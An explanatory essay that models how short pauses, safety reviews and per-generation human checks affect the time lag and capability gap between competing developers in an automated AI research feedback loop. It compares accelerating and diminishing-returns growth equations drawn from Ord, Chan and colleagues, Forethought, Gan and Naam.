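# Short delays and compounding gaps in automated AI research

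## What a delay, a lead and a software feedback loop are

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. Developers already delegate much of their coding and some of their experiments to these systems, and the leading companies aim to delegate the rest. If they succeed, they will create a feedback loop in which better systems do better research and that research yields better systems. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design improved successors and expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) starts from Good's passage and works out how fast such a loop could run.

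The companies and countries that might start the loop compete with one another, and some are further along than others. If the leader pauses for three weeks to test a system before letting it work on its successor, the effect on its lead depends on how the pace of progress changes inside the loop. People who have modelled the loop disagree about that.

### Software progress and the speed of its loop

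Developers can improve AI by using more chips, and so more processing power (which the field calls "compute"), or by getting more out of the chips they have. Software progress is the second of these. It includes improvements to a model's design, training methods and training data, and to the tools built around it. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress by the compute needed to train a model to a given capability. If a new technique cuts that compute to a third, the effect is the same as tripling the developer's training compute. One of the essay's examples is gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that does much better than the older GPT-3 on a standard knowledge test, although both took the same amount of compute to train.

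Gains from better algorithms have been large for as long as anyone has measured them. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training an image classifier to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same years. For language models, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 3 times a year from better algorithms, against about 1.3 times a year from chips getting cheaper. Epoch AI's more recent best guess for algorithms is 10 times a year, with a plausible range from 2 to 50. In the essay giving that estimate, Anson Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" because developers often keep training compute secret and few tests of capability last long enough to show a trend.

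Gains in software also feed back into research faster than gains in chips. A better chip design has to go through manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a developer can use an improved AI system for research almost as soon as it exists. (Most of the group of 22 are academics or policy researchers, and a few work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.) The software loop still takes time because training a frontier model can last three months or more, though developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time.

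A software intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress that comes from software improvements alone, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Developers would presumably keep buying chips, but assuming a fixed stock shows what the software feedback loop could do on its own.

### Full automation and a workforce of copies

Full automation is the point at which AI systems can do all the work of AI research without human researchers. It matters largely because AI systems can be copied. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run a great many copies at once. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research non-profit Forethought, estimated that a developer could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a frontier model of that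 time, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

To estimate how large an AI research workforce a single developer could run in 2026, Chan and colleagues start with OpenAI's compute for running models, which they put at enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues count that as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for a day's work taking ten times more or fewer tokens, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. In the main text they claim only the lower end, "at least millions" of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ.

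The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), which estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The two estimates share a method, so their agreement is weak confirmation. A cruder calculation, dividing OpenAI's computing capacity by an estimate of the human brain's, gave Epoch AI only about 100,000. Epoch AI also counted workers only on tasks that AI can already do, whereas Chan and colleagues have to assume that a system with expert research skill would need about as much compute to run as today's systems do. That assumption could be wrong. Forethought considers a case in which the first such systems need thousands of seconds of processing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, at least until the systems needed less processing. The estimate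 also uses all the compute that OpenAI has for running models, including what now serves its customers, so a developer that wanted the full workforce would have to stop serving them.

More researchers may also be a poor substitute for better ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates efficiency, which lets a developer run more automated research on the same chips, from capability, which increases the share of research tasks that AI can do. Standard growth models merge the two. He notes that they imply enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models, and he finds this implausible. In a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell raises the related worry that people or machines must divide, coordinate and combine the work of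 millions of virtual researchers, which may limit how much the extra researchers help.

### Software level, doubling time and returns to research effort

The software level, A, is how much AI capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute. Efficiency gains fit this definition easily, because halving the chips a system needs doubles the software level. New abilities are harder to place. Forethought's convention is that a capability improvement doubles the software level if it raises the AI's total cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how best to weigh the two kinds of improvement against each other, so any number involving A is somewhat vague.

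The doubling time is how long the software level takes to double. Forethought uses about six months for the period before automation, and Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months. Epoch AI's range of 2- to 50-fold growth a year corresponds to a doubling time between twelve months and about two.

Once AI does the research, how the software doubling time changes depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times the software level doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In a toy model from Forethought, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. The same chips can then run two researchers, but ideas have become harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes three, the two researchers need a month and a half, and progress speeds up (r is above 1). If it takes four, they need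 two months, and the pace holds steady (r equals 1). If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows (r is below 1).

With a first doubling that takes a month, the next ones run as follows on Forethought's figures, which ignore duplicated work:

- r = 3: 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days, 4.8 days.
- r = 1: a month every time. With r = 0.7: 41 days, 55 days, 74 days, 100 days.

Even when r is 0.7, the software level rises about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, so a loop that is slowing down can still be fast by ordinary standards. Economists of innovation write r as lambda divided by beta. Lambda is how strongly more research labour speeds up progress. In most fields, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work. Beta is how fast new ideas get harder to find.

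The initial speed-up, when the automated workforce first arrives, is separate from r. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates this speed-up at between 2 and 32 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8, and then examines whether progress accelerates or slows from there.

### Time lag and capability gap

The distance between two developers can be measured as a time lag or a capability gap, and much of the disagreement about delay comes from confusing the two. The time lag is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same software level. The capability gap is the ratio of the leader's software level to the follower's at a given moment.

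If a follower moves along exactly the same path as the leader, one month later, the lag stays at one month. The gap depends on how much the leader progresses in a month. If the doubling time is constant over that month, the gap is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time.

| Leader's doubling time | Time lag | Capability gap | Gap in old-pace months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (the old pace) | 1 month | 1.12 | 1 |
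| 1 month | 1 month | 2 | 6 |
| a quarter of a month | 1 month | 16 | 24 |

The last column converts the gap into old-pace months, the number of months the same progress would have taken at the pace before the acceleration. A sixteenfold gap is four doublings, which would take two years at six months each. A follower can therefore be one month behind on the calendar and two years behind at the old pace. The gap can widen even while the lag shrinks. If a follower cut its lag from one month to two weeks as the doubling time fell from six months to one week, the gap would grow from 1.12 to 4. If the doubling time lengthens instead, the gap narrows at a constant lag.

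The software level does not include how many chips each side has. A follower with half the leader's software level but twice as many chips could run about as much automated research, so a capability gap in this sense is not necessarily a gap in total research power.

Neither quantity measures how long a leader could stop before a follower caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a leading and a following country, calls this the catch-up time. In its scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to draw level with a leader that halts, because most of the follower's speed comes from copying and there is less left to copy as it closes in. If both countries pause, the gap stays fixed. But after two years of pausing, a follower that secretly resumed could close the same gap in 5.7 months, because chips would have kept accumulating. (Gan measures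 the gap as a difference on an index, while the table above uses a ratio.) The six and twelve months are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents his results as a scenario, not as estimates of real countries' positions.

### One-off and recurring delays

A one-off delay is a single pause, such as three weeks of testing before a developer first lets its systems do research unaided. A recurring delay is a pause repeated with every new generation of systems, such as a human review of each successor before it takes over. Ord lists measures that governments or companies might impose on the loop, including enforced pauses at set capability levels, limits on how much capability may rise in a month, and a requirement to keep meaningful human control. A pause at one capability level is close to a one-off delay, while monthly limits and human control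 would constrain the loop for as long as they lasted.

The difference between a single pause and a delay at every generation is easy to miss while generations are long. Take a developer whose successive generations need 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 weeks, or 46.5 weeks in total. A single one-week pause makes the total 47.5 weeks, and a one-week review of every generation makes it 51.5 weeks. The review adds only 4% to the first generation but two thirds to the fifth. With each generation, the developer falls another week behind an identical rival that skips the reviews, and no generation can take less than a week however good the systems get. Ord shows that progress cannot run off towards infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, and a fixed review at every generation stops it from doing so.

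A developer considering a pause, a safety check or a rule that a person must approve each new system may be told that rivals will use the delay to gain ground. Gan describes the same objection applied to states, that a government that restrains its own industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign programme. Ord expects the software feedback loop to widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and to make a winner-take-all contest more likely. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, though they add that the spread of technology to others could help keep power in check.

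One view is that progress inside the loop compounds, so a developer that loses a few weeks at the start can end up facing a rival many times more capable. The other is that diminishing returns, a fixed supply of compute and copying keep the gap steady or close it, so the developer loses little more than those weeks.

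## The case that compounding turns weeks of delay into a large gap

### Who argues that small leads become decisive

The argument that a short lead could settle a contest over AI reached a wide audience in 2024 through *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter on the United States and China, he expects the leading country to set superintelligent systems to work on military research, and he thinks they could make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to the coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's army roughly matched the US-led coalition in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years behind, and it lost more than 3,000 tanks to the coalition's 31. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just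 as decisive.

If military technology moves ten times as fast as before, a country two or three years behind is missing progress that would once have taken 20 or 30 years.

Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that in a fast intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". A few months might separate systems of roughly human ability from substantially superhuman ones, which might be able to disable another country's armed forces by hacking, before anyone had built new weapons. He doesn't make this claim about a lead of weeks. He also wants the leader to use part of its lead for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months in the middle of the explosion. He thinks a country two years ahead could do that, but one two months ahead would have no margin for safety.

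In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the leading American company's AI systems have made its algorithmic progress 25 times faster by August 2027. The Chinese company is two months behind, with a tenfold speed-up, and Chinese leaders conclude that "small differences in AI capabilities today mean critical gaps in military capability tomorrow". The scenario attributes the Chinese company's slower pace mainly to its having half as much compute as its American rival, so timing explains only part of the difference. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, goes further in its commentary on the scenario, *AI Expert Predictions for 2027*. It expects small advantages to "compound on themselves" and become an insurmountable lead within a few months.

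The case that a few weeks matter extends these writers' reasoning to a faster pace of progress, though none of them claims that a few weeks would decide anything. In *AI 2027*, the leader's algorithmic progress reaches 50 times the old rate in September 2027, or about a year of progress every week. A company that stopped for three weeks of testing at that point would forgo about three years of progress at the old rate, which a rival that kept going at the same pace would make.

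The step from a short delay to a large gap follows mostly from mathematics, but a large gap does not necessarily bring a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants an intelligence explosion for the sake of argument and still finds it unclear whether the leader would gain such an advantage.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists use for research in general:

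dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the software level, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponents contain lambda (λ) and beta (β), whose ratio is r.

While people do the research, E is roughly the number of researchers, and a better software level does little to raise it. Full automation changes that, because each doubling of the software level lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. E is then proportional to A, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the first equation gives

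dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

where c is k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ − β). When λ is larger than β, which is the same as r above 1, every rise in the software level also raises the growth rate.

Ord derives the same equation and points out that it counts only gains in efficiency. The developer gets more and more copies of a researcher that never improves, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because developers could also make the systems smarter and would presumably do some of both. Chan and colleagues extend the equation to smarter systems by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

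When λ exceeds β, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ × (1 − t/T)^(−1/(λ − β))

Here A₀ is the starting software level, and T is 1 divided by the product of (λ − β) and the starting growth rate. The pace multiplier is 1/(1 − t/T). It reaches 2 halfway to T, 5 at four fifths of the way and 10 at nine tenths, so most of the acceleration comes late.

At time T the formula gives an infinite software level. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes this would happen, and expects some factor missing from the equation to take over first. He adds that even if a curve of this kind fits only for a short time, it can describe an enormous range of capability. The argument about delay requires only such a temporary fit.

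Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of published estimates for three subfields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of the software level multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The pace rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months and round up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

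The continuous formula gives about 15 months. The difference comes almost entirely from how the 4.5 months is defined. Chan and colleagues use it as the length of the first doubling, but in the formula it can be the doubling time at the starting pace. Progress speeds up during the first doubling, so under the second definition that doubling takes 3.9 months.

A λ of 1.40 is also unusual. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Most economists expect duplicated work to keep λ at 1 or below. If λ falls to 0.6, the value Forethought uses, and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, the 15 months become about 35, so the timing depends on λ as well as on r.

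### A constant lag and a widening gap

In the growth equation, the speed of progress depends only on the software level already reached. A developer that starts from the same level four weeks later therefore goes through the same levels at the same speeds and reaches each one four weeks later. If the leader's path is A(t), the follower's is A(t − D), where D is the delay, so the time lag stays at D.

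This holds whatever the value of r. The capability gap, A(t) divided by A(t − D), keeps growing for as long as progress accelerates.

Chan and colleagues model a single developer with no rival. The table adds an identical rival to their equation, which makes no progress for the first four weeks after full automation and then starts. It assumes a doubling time of 4.5 months at the starting pace. The table's figures are calculated from Chan and colleagues' values but are not their results.

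| Leader's pace multiplier | Months since the leader started | Follower's pace multiplier | Capability gap | Gap in old-pace months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.16 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 15.8 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 12.4 |

The lag is four weeks in every row. In the first row, the follower is just starting and is behind by only those four weeks, or about 0.9 months of progress at the old pace. By the time the leader's pace has risen tenfold, the same lag equals about seven months of progress at the old pace, and the leader's software level is three times the follower's. With equal numbers of chips, the leader can then run three times as many automated researchers.

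The gap in old-pace months equals the lag multiplied by the leader's average pace over the most recent period of that length. In the fourth row, the leader's pace averaged about eight times the old one during the preceding four weeks, or 0.92 months, which gives a gap of about 7.3 months. λ and β therefore affect the gap at a given pace much less than they affect how long the leader takes to reach that pace. With λ at 0.6 and r unchanged, the gap at tenfold pace is about eight old-pace months instead of seven, although the leader needs 35 months to reach that pace.

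The timing of the pause also doesn't affect the later gap. A developer that stops for four weeks on the first day and one that stops for four weeks when its research is running at ten times the starting pace both end up four weeks behind an identical rival that never paused, so their gaps are the same once both pauses are over. The early pause seems to matter less only because its gap takes more than a year to show.

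*AI 2027* contains the same pattern. The American company's speed-up is tenfold in June and 25-fold in August. The Chinese company, two months behind, has a tenfold speed-up in August. Its two-month lag equals between 20 and 50 months of algorithmic progress at the old pace, depending on how the leader's pace rose over the summer.

A late lab's lag stays exactly constant only while its compute does. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab that keeps buying chips and doubles its compute every six months. A lab that starts late then has more compute at each stage than an on-time lab had at that stage. Gan shows that the late lab can use a smaller share of its chips to repeat the on-time lab's path exactly, reaching every milestone the same number of months late. After a year's delay, it needs only an eighth of its compute for research that took half of the on-time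 lab's, and it can use the rest for safety work or customers.

A late lab that kept half its compute on research would recover some of the lost time. In Gan's scenario, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, development takes 18 months at full speed, and better models make research ten times as fast by the end. If we put a four-week delay into his equations, the late lab finishes only about ten days behind. Even so, its gap in progress grows from about 1% of the distance between the first and last milestones at the start to about 10% when the punctual lab finishes. More compute shortens the lag but also speeds up the leader, and these two effects roughly cancel, so the gap widens mainly because better software speeds up research.

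Gan's paper is about rules that limit how late any milestone may arrive, so that a regulator can slow a leading lab without letting a rival overtake it. These rules limit the time lag but not the capability gap, which can grow many times over while the lag stays within the permitted number of months.

### A delay at every doubling

Suppose a developer spends two extra weeks reviewing its systems at each of the nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' calculation. The reviews add 18 weeks, which lengthens the total from 17 months to about 21. The first review adds only about a tenth to a doubling that takes 4.5 months, but the last nearly doubles the length of the ninth doubling, from 15 days to 29.

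An identical rival that skips the reviews finishes its ninth doubling while the careful developer is still working on its sixth. The rival's software level is then about ten times as high. If the developer had paused only once, for two weeks, the rival's level at that point would be slightly less than twice the developer's.

If the careful developer reviews every doubling for two weeks, its doubling time also stays above two weeks. The old doubling time was 4.5 months, about 9.8 times as long, so the developer's pace can never reach ten times the old one. The rival passes ten times the old pace and keeps accelerating for as long as the equation holds.

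The developer could get around this limit by doing fewer reviews per doubling. Ord shows that if every generation improves on the last by a larger factor, the software level can grow faster than exponentially with a fixed generation time, and the doubling time still shrinks towards zero. Two weeks of review per generation would then add less and less time to each doubling, but the reviewers would have to judge a bigger step each time. A follower one generation behind could still be far behind despite the fixed generation time, because the last generation can be a larger jump than all the earlier ones together.

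Ordinary development also involves a delay in every round, even if nobody adds a review. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this delay as the time a developer needs to turn an improvement into a working, validated successor. Only then does the improvement raise research productivity. The model's reproduction number is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 it fades. If λ and β are constant and all the gains carry through to the next system, this number is λ/β, the same as r.

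More research throughput speeds up the growth of a small lead only up to a limit, which is the logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the delay. With Chan and colleagues' values and a three-month cycle, a small lead, measured in doublings of the software level, takes at least about six months to double. In the equation with no waiting time, such a lead doubles in about 25 days once the pace has reached ten times the old one.

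This is a considerable weakness in the argument that weeks matter. A leader whose models take three months to train cannot compound a few weeks' lead at close to the rate in the table. How serious the weakness is depends on how far developers can shorten the cycle. With a two-week cycle, the lead could double in about a month at the fastest. Burtsev's formula is also a local approximation, which treats conditions as steady around the current pace.

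### A jump at the start

Chan and colleagues start their calculation at today's pace, as if the arrival of millions of automated researchers made no immediate difference. Forethought's simulation, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, adds an initial speed-up and a limit on software progress. Its results depend on the size of the speed-up, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches the limit.

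For the first parameter, Davidson and Houlden imagine a developer replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times the research labour, but the pace rises far less, because the developer has no more chips for experiments than before and parallel researchers duplicate one another's work. In a simple economic model with both effects, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply a speed-up of about 10 times for software when asked directly, and 28 times when asked about separate sources of speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, because earlier and weaker systems would probably have found the easiest improvements already.

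They estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, based on past estimates that they adjusted partly by judgement. On these figures, progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating after the initial jump. They put the ceiling 6 to 16 years of AI progress away, at recent rates, but say this involves a fair amount of guesswork. As software approaches the ceiling, the model lowers r step by step to zero.

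Forethought then simulates thousands of random combinations of these values. In 57% of them, software alone produces at least three years' worth of overall AI progress within one year, and in 18% it produces at least ten. For the same progress within four months, the shares are 41% and 12%. Chips and software have recently contributed about half each to overall progress, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires about six years' worth of software progress.

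These results don't directly cover rivals, but the shortcut can convert them into gaps between a leader and a follower. If the leader makes six years of software progress in a year, its average pace is six times the old one, so a four-week lag is worth about five and a half months of software progress at the old pace, on average during that year. If it makes twenty years of software progress, which is ten years of overall progress, the same lag is worth about 18 months. In Forethought's model, the first case or something faster has slightly better than even odds, and the second has roughly a one in five chance.

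It is harder to say how much a gap of that size would matter in practice. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of what a millionfold rise in the effective compute behind AI systems might bring: a thousand times as many copies, thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. That rise is about six years of overall progress, and a half-year gap is a small fraction of it.

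With the median values, acceleration after the jump is mild. The software doubling time drops at once from three months to 11 days. The next doubling takes about 97% as long, compared with 76% in Chan and colleagues' calculation, because Forethought assumes that extra labour speeds up research much less. The pace rises from eight times the old one to a peak of nine to eleven times, then falls. The peak depends on how one converts the distance to the ceiling into doublings.

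A follower that stands still for the first four weeks is therefore about seven old-pace months behind when it starts, and between eight and ten behind at the peak. The initial jump in pace accounts for most of that gap, and it would put the follower the same seven months behind if r were exactly 1 and nothing compounded afterwards. The gap from a short delay thus depends mainly on the size of the initial speed-up. In Forethought's model, doubling the speed-up doubles the pace throughout. With a twofold speed-up, the bottom of the model's range, a follower delayed by four weeks is a little under two old-pace months behind on the day it starts. With a 32-fold speed-up, the top of the range, it is more than two old-pace years behind.

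Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. The model holds compute constant, which they consider conservative. It also assumes that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, check their safety or assess legal risk, so none of its runs include such delays.

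## The case that diminishing returns keep the gap steady or close it

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the gap widens because their λ is larger than their β. In the same equation, the gap stays constant if β equals λ and shrinks on its own if β is larger. Most people who think β is at least as large as λ are arguing about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. They seldom discuss pauses, so what their view implies for a developer that stops for a few weeks has to be derived from the mathematics.

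### Why ideas get harder to find

The growth equation goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. In Ord's account, β measures "fishing out", since researchers find the easier ideas first, and λ reflects "stepping on toes", or duplicated work.

In Jones's model, technology can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing too. The growth rate of technology then settles at r times the growth rate of the research workforce. If r is 0.7 and the number of researchers rises by 10% a year, technology improves by about 7% a year. Jones suggested that better technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially, and that the growing population had kept technology advancing.

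Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors looked for this pattern in real industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that stable growth has needed ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

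This shows that β is above zero, but not that it is above λ. Over roughly the same four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while the research workforce doubled a little more than four times, so by the steady-growth rule, r for chips was close to 5. If the number of chip researchers had grown in step with chip density, progress would have accelerated even though each idea was harder to find than the last. The sceptics are therefore right only if returns diminish much faster in AI software than they did in chips. That is possible but uncertain, since Forethought's range for r in AI software is 0.4 to 3.6.

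A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, suggests that designing machines may have diminishing returns like those in chess. In its example, the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of the machine's intelligence, so intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly. In the growth equation, linear growth means β = λ + 1, so r is at most one half if λ is no higher than 1. The post calls such returns "very plausible" for machine design but adds that nobody can know for sure.

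Progress could also hold steady because automation is incomplete. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a result by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones that automating invention makes growth accelerate if machines can do all of it, but growth stays steady if people still have to do a sufficiently important part. OpenAI (2026) similarly expects the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate to take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

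### A gap that stays the same

If λ equals β, so that r is 1, the exponent in dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β) is 1, and the solution is ordinary exponential growth:

A(t) = A₀ × e^(ct)

A follower that starts D months later has capability A₀ × e^(c(t − D)). Dividing the leader's capability by the follower's gives a gap of e^(cD), which doesn't depend on t. With Chan and colleagues' doubling time of 4.5 months, a four-week delay leaves the leader 15% ahead both on the day the follower starts and ten years later.

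A steady gap can still be large. After an eightfold initial speed-up, the median in Forethought's model, the leader's software level would remain about three times the follower's permanently.

### A gap that closes without copying

When β is larger than λ, so that r is below 1, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ × (1 + (β − λ) × g × t)^(1/(β − λ))

where g is the growth rate at the start. The software level keeps rising without limit, but its growth rate falls in proportion to 1/(1 + (β − λ)gt). For a follower that starts D months later, t − D replaces t. As t grows, subtracting D matters less and less, and the ratio of the two levels drifts to 1. The follower doesn't have to copy anything. Both developers are slowing down, and the leader is further along the slowdown.

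This example assumes λ = 0.7, β = 1, a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, equal chips and a four-week delay. The figures below follow from the equation by arithmetic and do not appear in any published study.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's pace multiplier | Capability gap | Gap in doublings | Gap in old-pace months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
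| 24 | 0.47 | 1.07 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 0.27 | 1.04 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The time lag is four weeks in every row, as it was when progress accelerated. After two years, the gap is half its initial size, although the leader's software level has risen twelvefold.

An initial speed-up widens the gap at first and then makes it close faster. If progress starts eight times as fast, the leader's software level is 2.7 times the follower's when the follower begins. The ratio falls to 1.24 one year after the leader's start and 1.12 two years after. Once the slowdown is well under way, the size of the initial speed-up hardly matters, and the gap depends mostly on the delay as a fraction of the time since the leader started and on the difference between β and λ.

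The gap can close very slowly, however. With λ at 0.95 instead of 0.7, a delay that puts the follower 0.2 doublings behind at the start still leaves it 0.17 behind two years later. The ratio between the developers can also shrink while the absolute difference grows. Suppose each developer can run a million automated researchers at the starting software level. In the λ = 0.7 example, the leader has about 150,000 more than the follower when the follower begins. Two years after the leader's start, it has about 790,000 more, and the follower has over 11 million. Whether the leader's advantage has shrunk depends on whether percentages or absolute numbers matter more.

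### Why chips matter more than the starting date

So far the two developers have had equal compute. Ord writes the total research labour as the product of compute and the software level, C × A, which gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

where δ is a constant for the productivity of research. With more chips, a developer moves faster through every software level, by a factor of C^λ. If r is below 1 and each side's stock of chips is fixed, the solution is

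A^(β − λ) = A₀^(β − λ) + (β − λ) × δ × C^λ × t

The first term on the right is where the developer started, and it becomes negligible as the second term grows. In the ratio between two developers the time cancels too, and in the long run

A₁/A₂ = (C₁/C₂)^(λ/(β − λ))

This ratio does not depend on the starting date or the starting level. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, the exponent is 2.33, so a developer with 20% more chips ends up with about 1.5 times its rival's software level. It can also run about 1.8 times as many automated researchers, because it has more chips as well as better software.

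If the developer with 20% more chips pauses for four weeks, it still passes through each software level 14% faster than its rival. It draws level about 33 weeks after the rival started and stays ahead from then on. Its lead takes much longer to approach the full ratio of 1.5, reaching 17% two years after the rival's start and 32% after five.

The long-run exponent depends heavily on r. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, 20% more chips eventually make software 20% better. With λ = 0.9, they make it about five times better, though this takes a very long time. The Chinese company in *AI 2027* has half as much compute as its American rival. With λ = 0.7, its software level would eventually be a fifth of its rival's, whichever company had paused at the beginning.

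More chips can also overcome a delay when r is above 1. With Chan and colleagues' values, a developer with 20% more compute makes up a four-week delay in about four months, well before the steepest part of the acceleration. That developer then pulls away without limit, whereas if r were below 1 the gap would settle at a fixed ratio. A follower with the same number of chips gains ground only when r is below 1.

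When both developers keep buying chips, the effect of an early delay fades sooner. If the two developers in the λ = 0.7 example each double their compute every six months, on the same dates, progress speeds up as their compute grows, and the research the follower missed becomes a small share of the total. After two years, the capability gap is about 3% and the time lag has fallen from four weeks to about four days. This assumes the follower kept buying chips during its pause. If its purchases also slipped by four weeks, it would lose much of this benefit.

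The equation includes only the chips that run automated researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether research labour is a poor substitute for experiment compute. If it is, the supply of chips would matter even more.

### Naam's argument that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, argued in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion that the loop of AI improving AI would need to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI helps improve AI and expects systems to eventually do AI research on their own. He also expects superhuman results in fields such as formal mathematics and parts of software, where machines can generate their own practice problems and check the answers. But he doesn't expect a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough.

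Naam first uses OpenAI's records of its own research to argue that real research is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do coding tasks of about three hours at the same success rate. For a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Naam extrapolates to about four hours, 16 times OpenAI's internal figure. He says the tasks differ, but he thinks the discrepancy is too large for that to explain.

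Research without people would require the systems to chain many such tasks. If each short task succeeded 86% of the time and nobody corrected the failures, a chain of ten would succeed only about 22% of the time. Naam adds that Anthropic's chart shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks but completing none of them autonomously.

Naam next argues that a large increase in AI activity has produced only a small increase in research. His follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reports a 124-fold rise in OpenAI's token use per researcher, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If output grows as a power of input, these two numbers give an exponent of about 0.1. With that exponent, doubling the output takes 1,024 times the input, according to Naam's general table of diminishing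 returns.

The follow-up applies the same reasoning to large groups of AI agents. Naam finds that extra agents help a group solve many problems faster but do little to help it solve harder ones. His clearest evidence from larger teams suggests that these gains grow with the logarithm of the number of agents, or more slowly. Chan and colleagues assume instead that doubling research labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast. A logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power, so with logarithmic returns the effective λ keeps falling as the workforce grows. It eventually falls below any constant β above zero, which brings r below 1.

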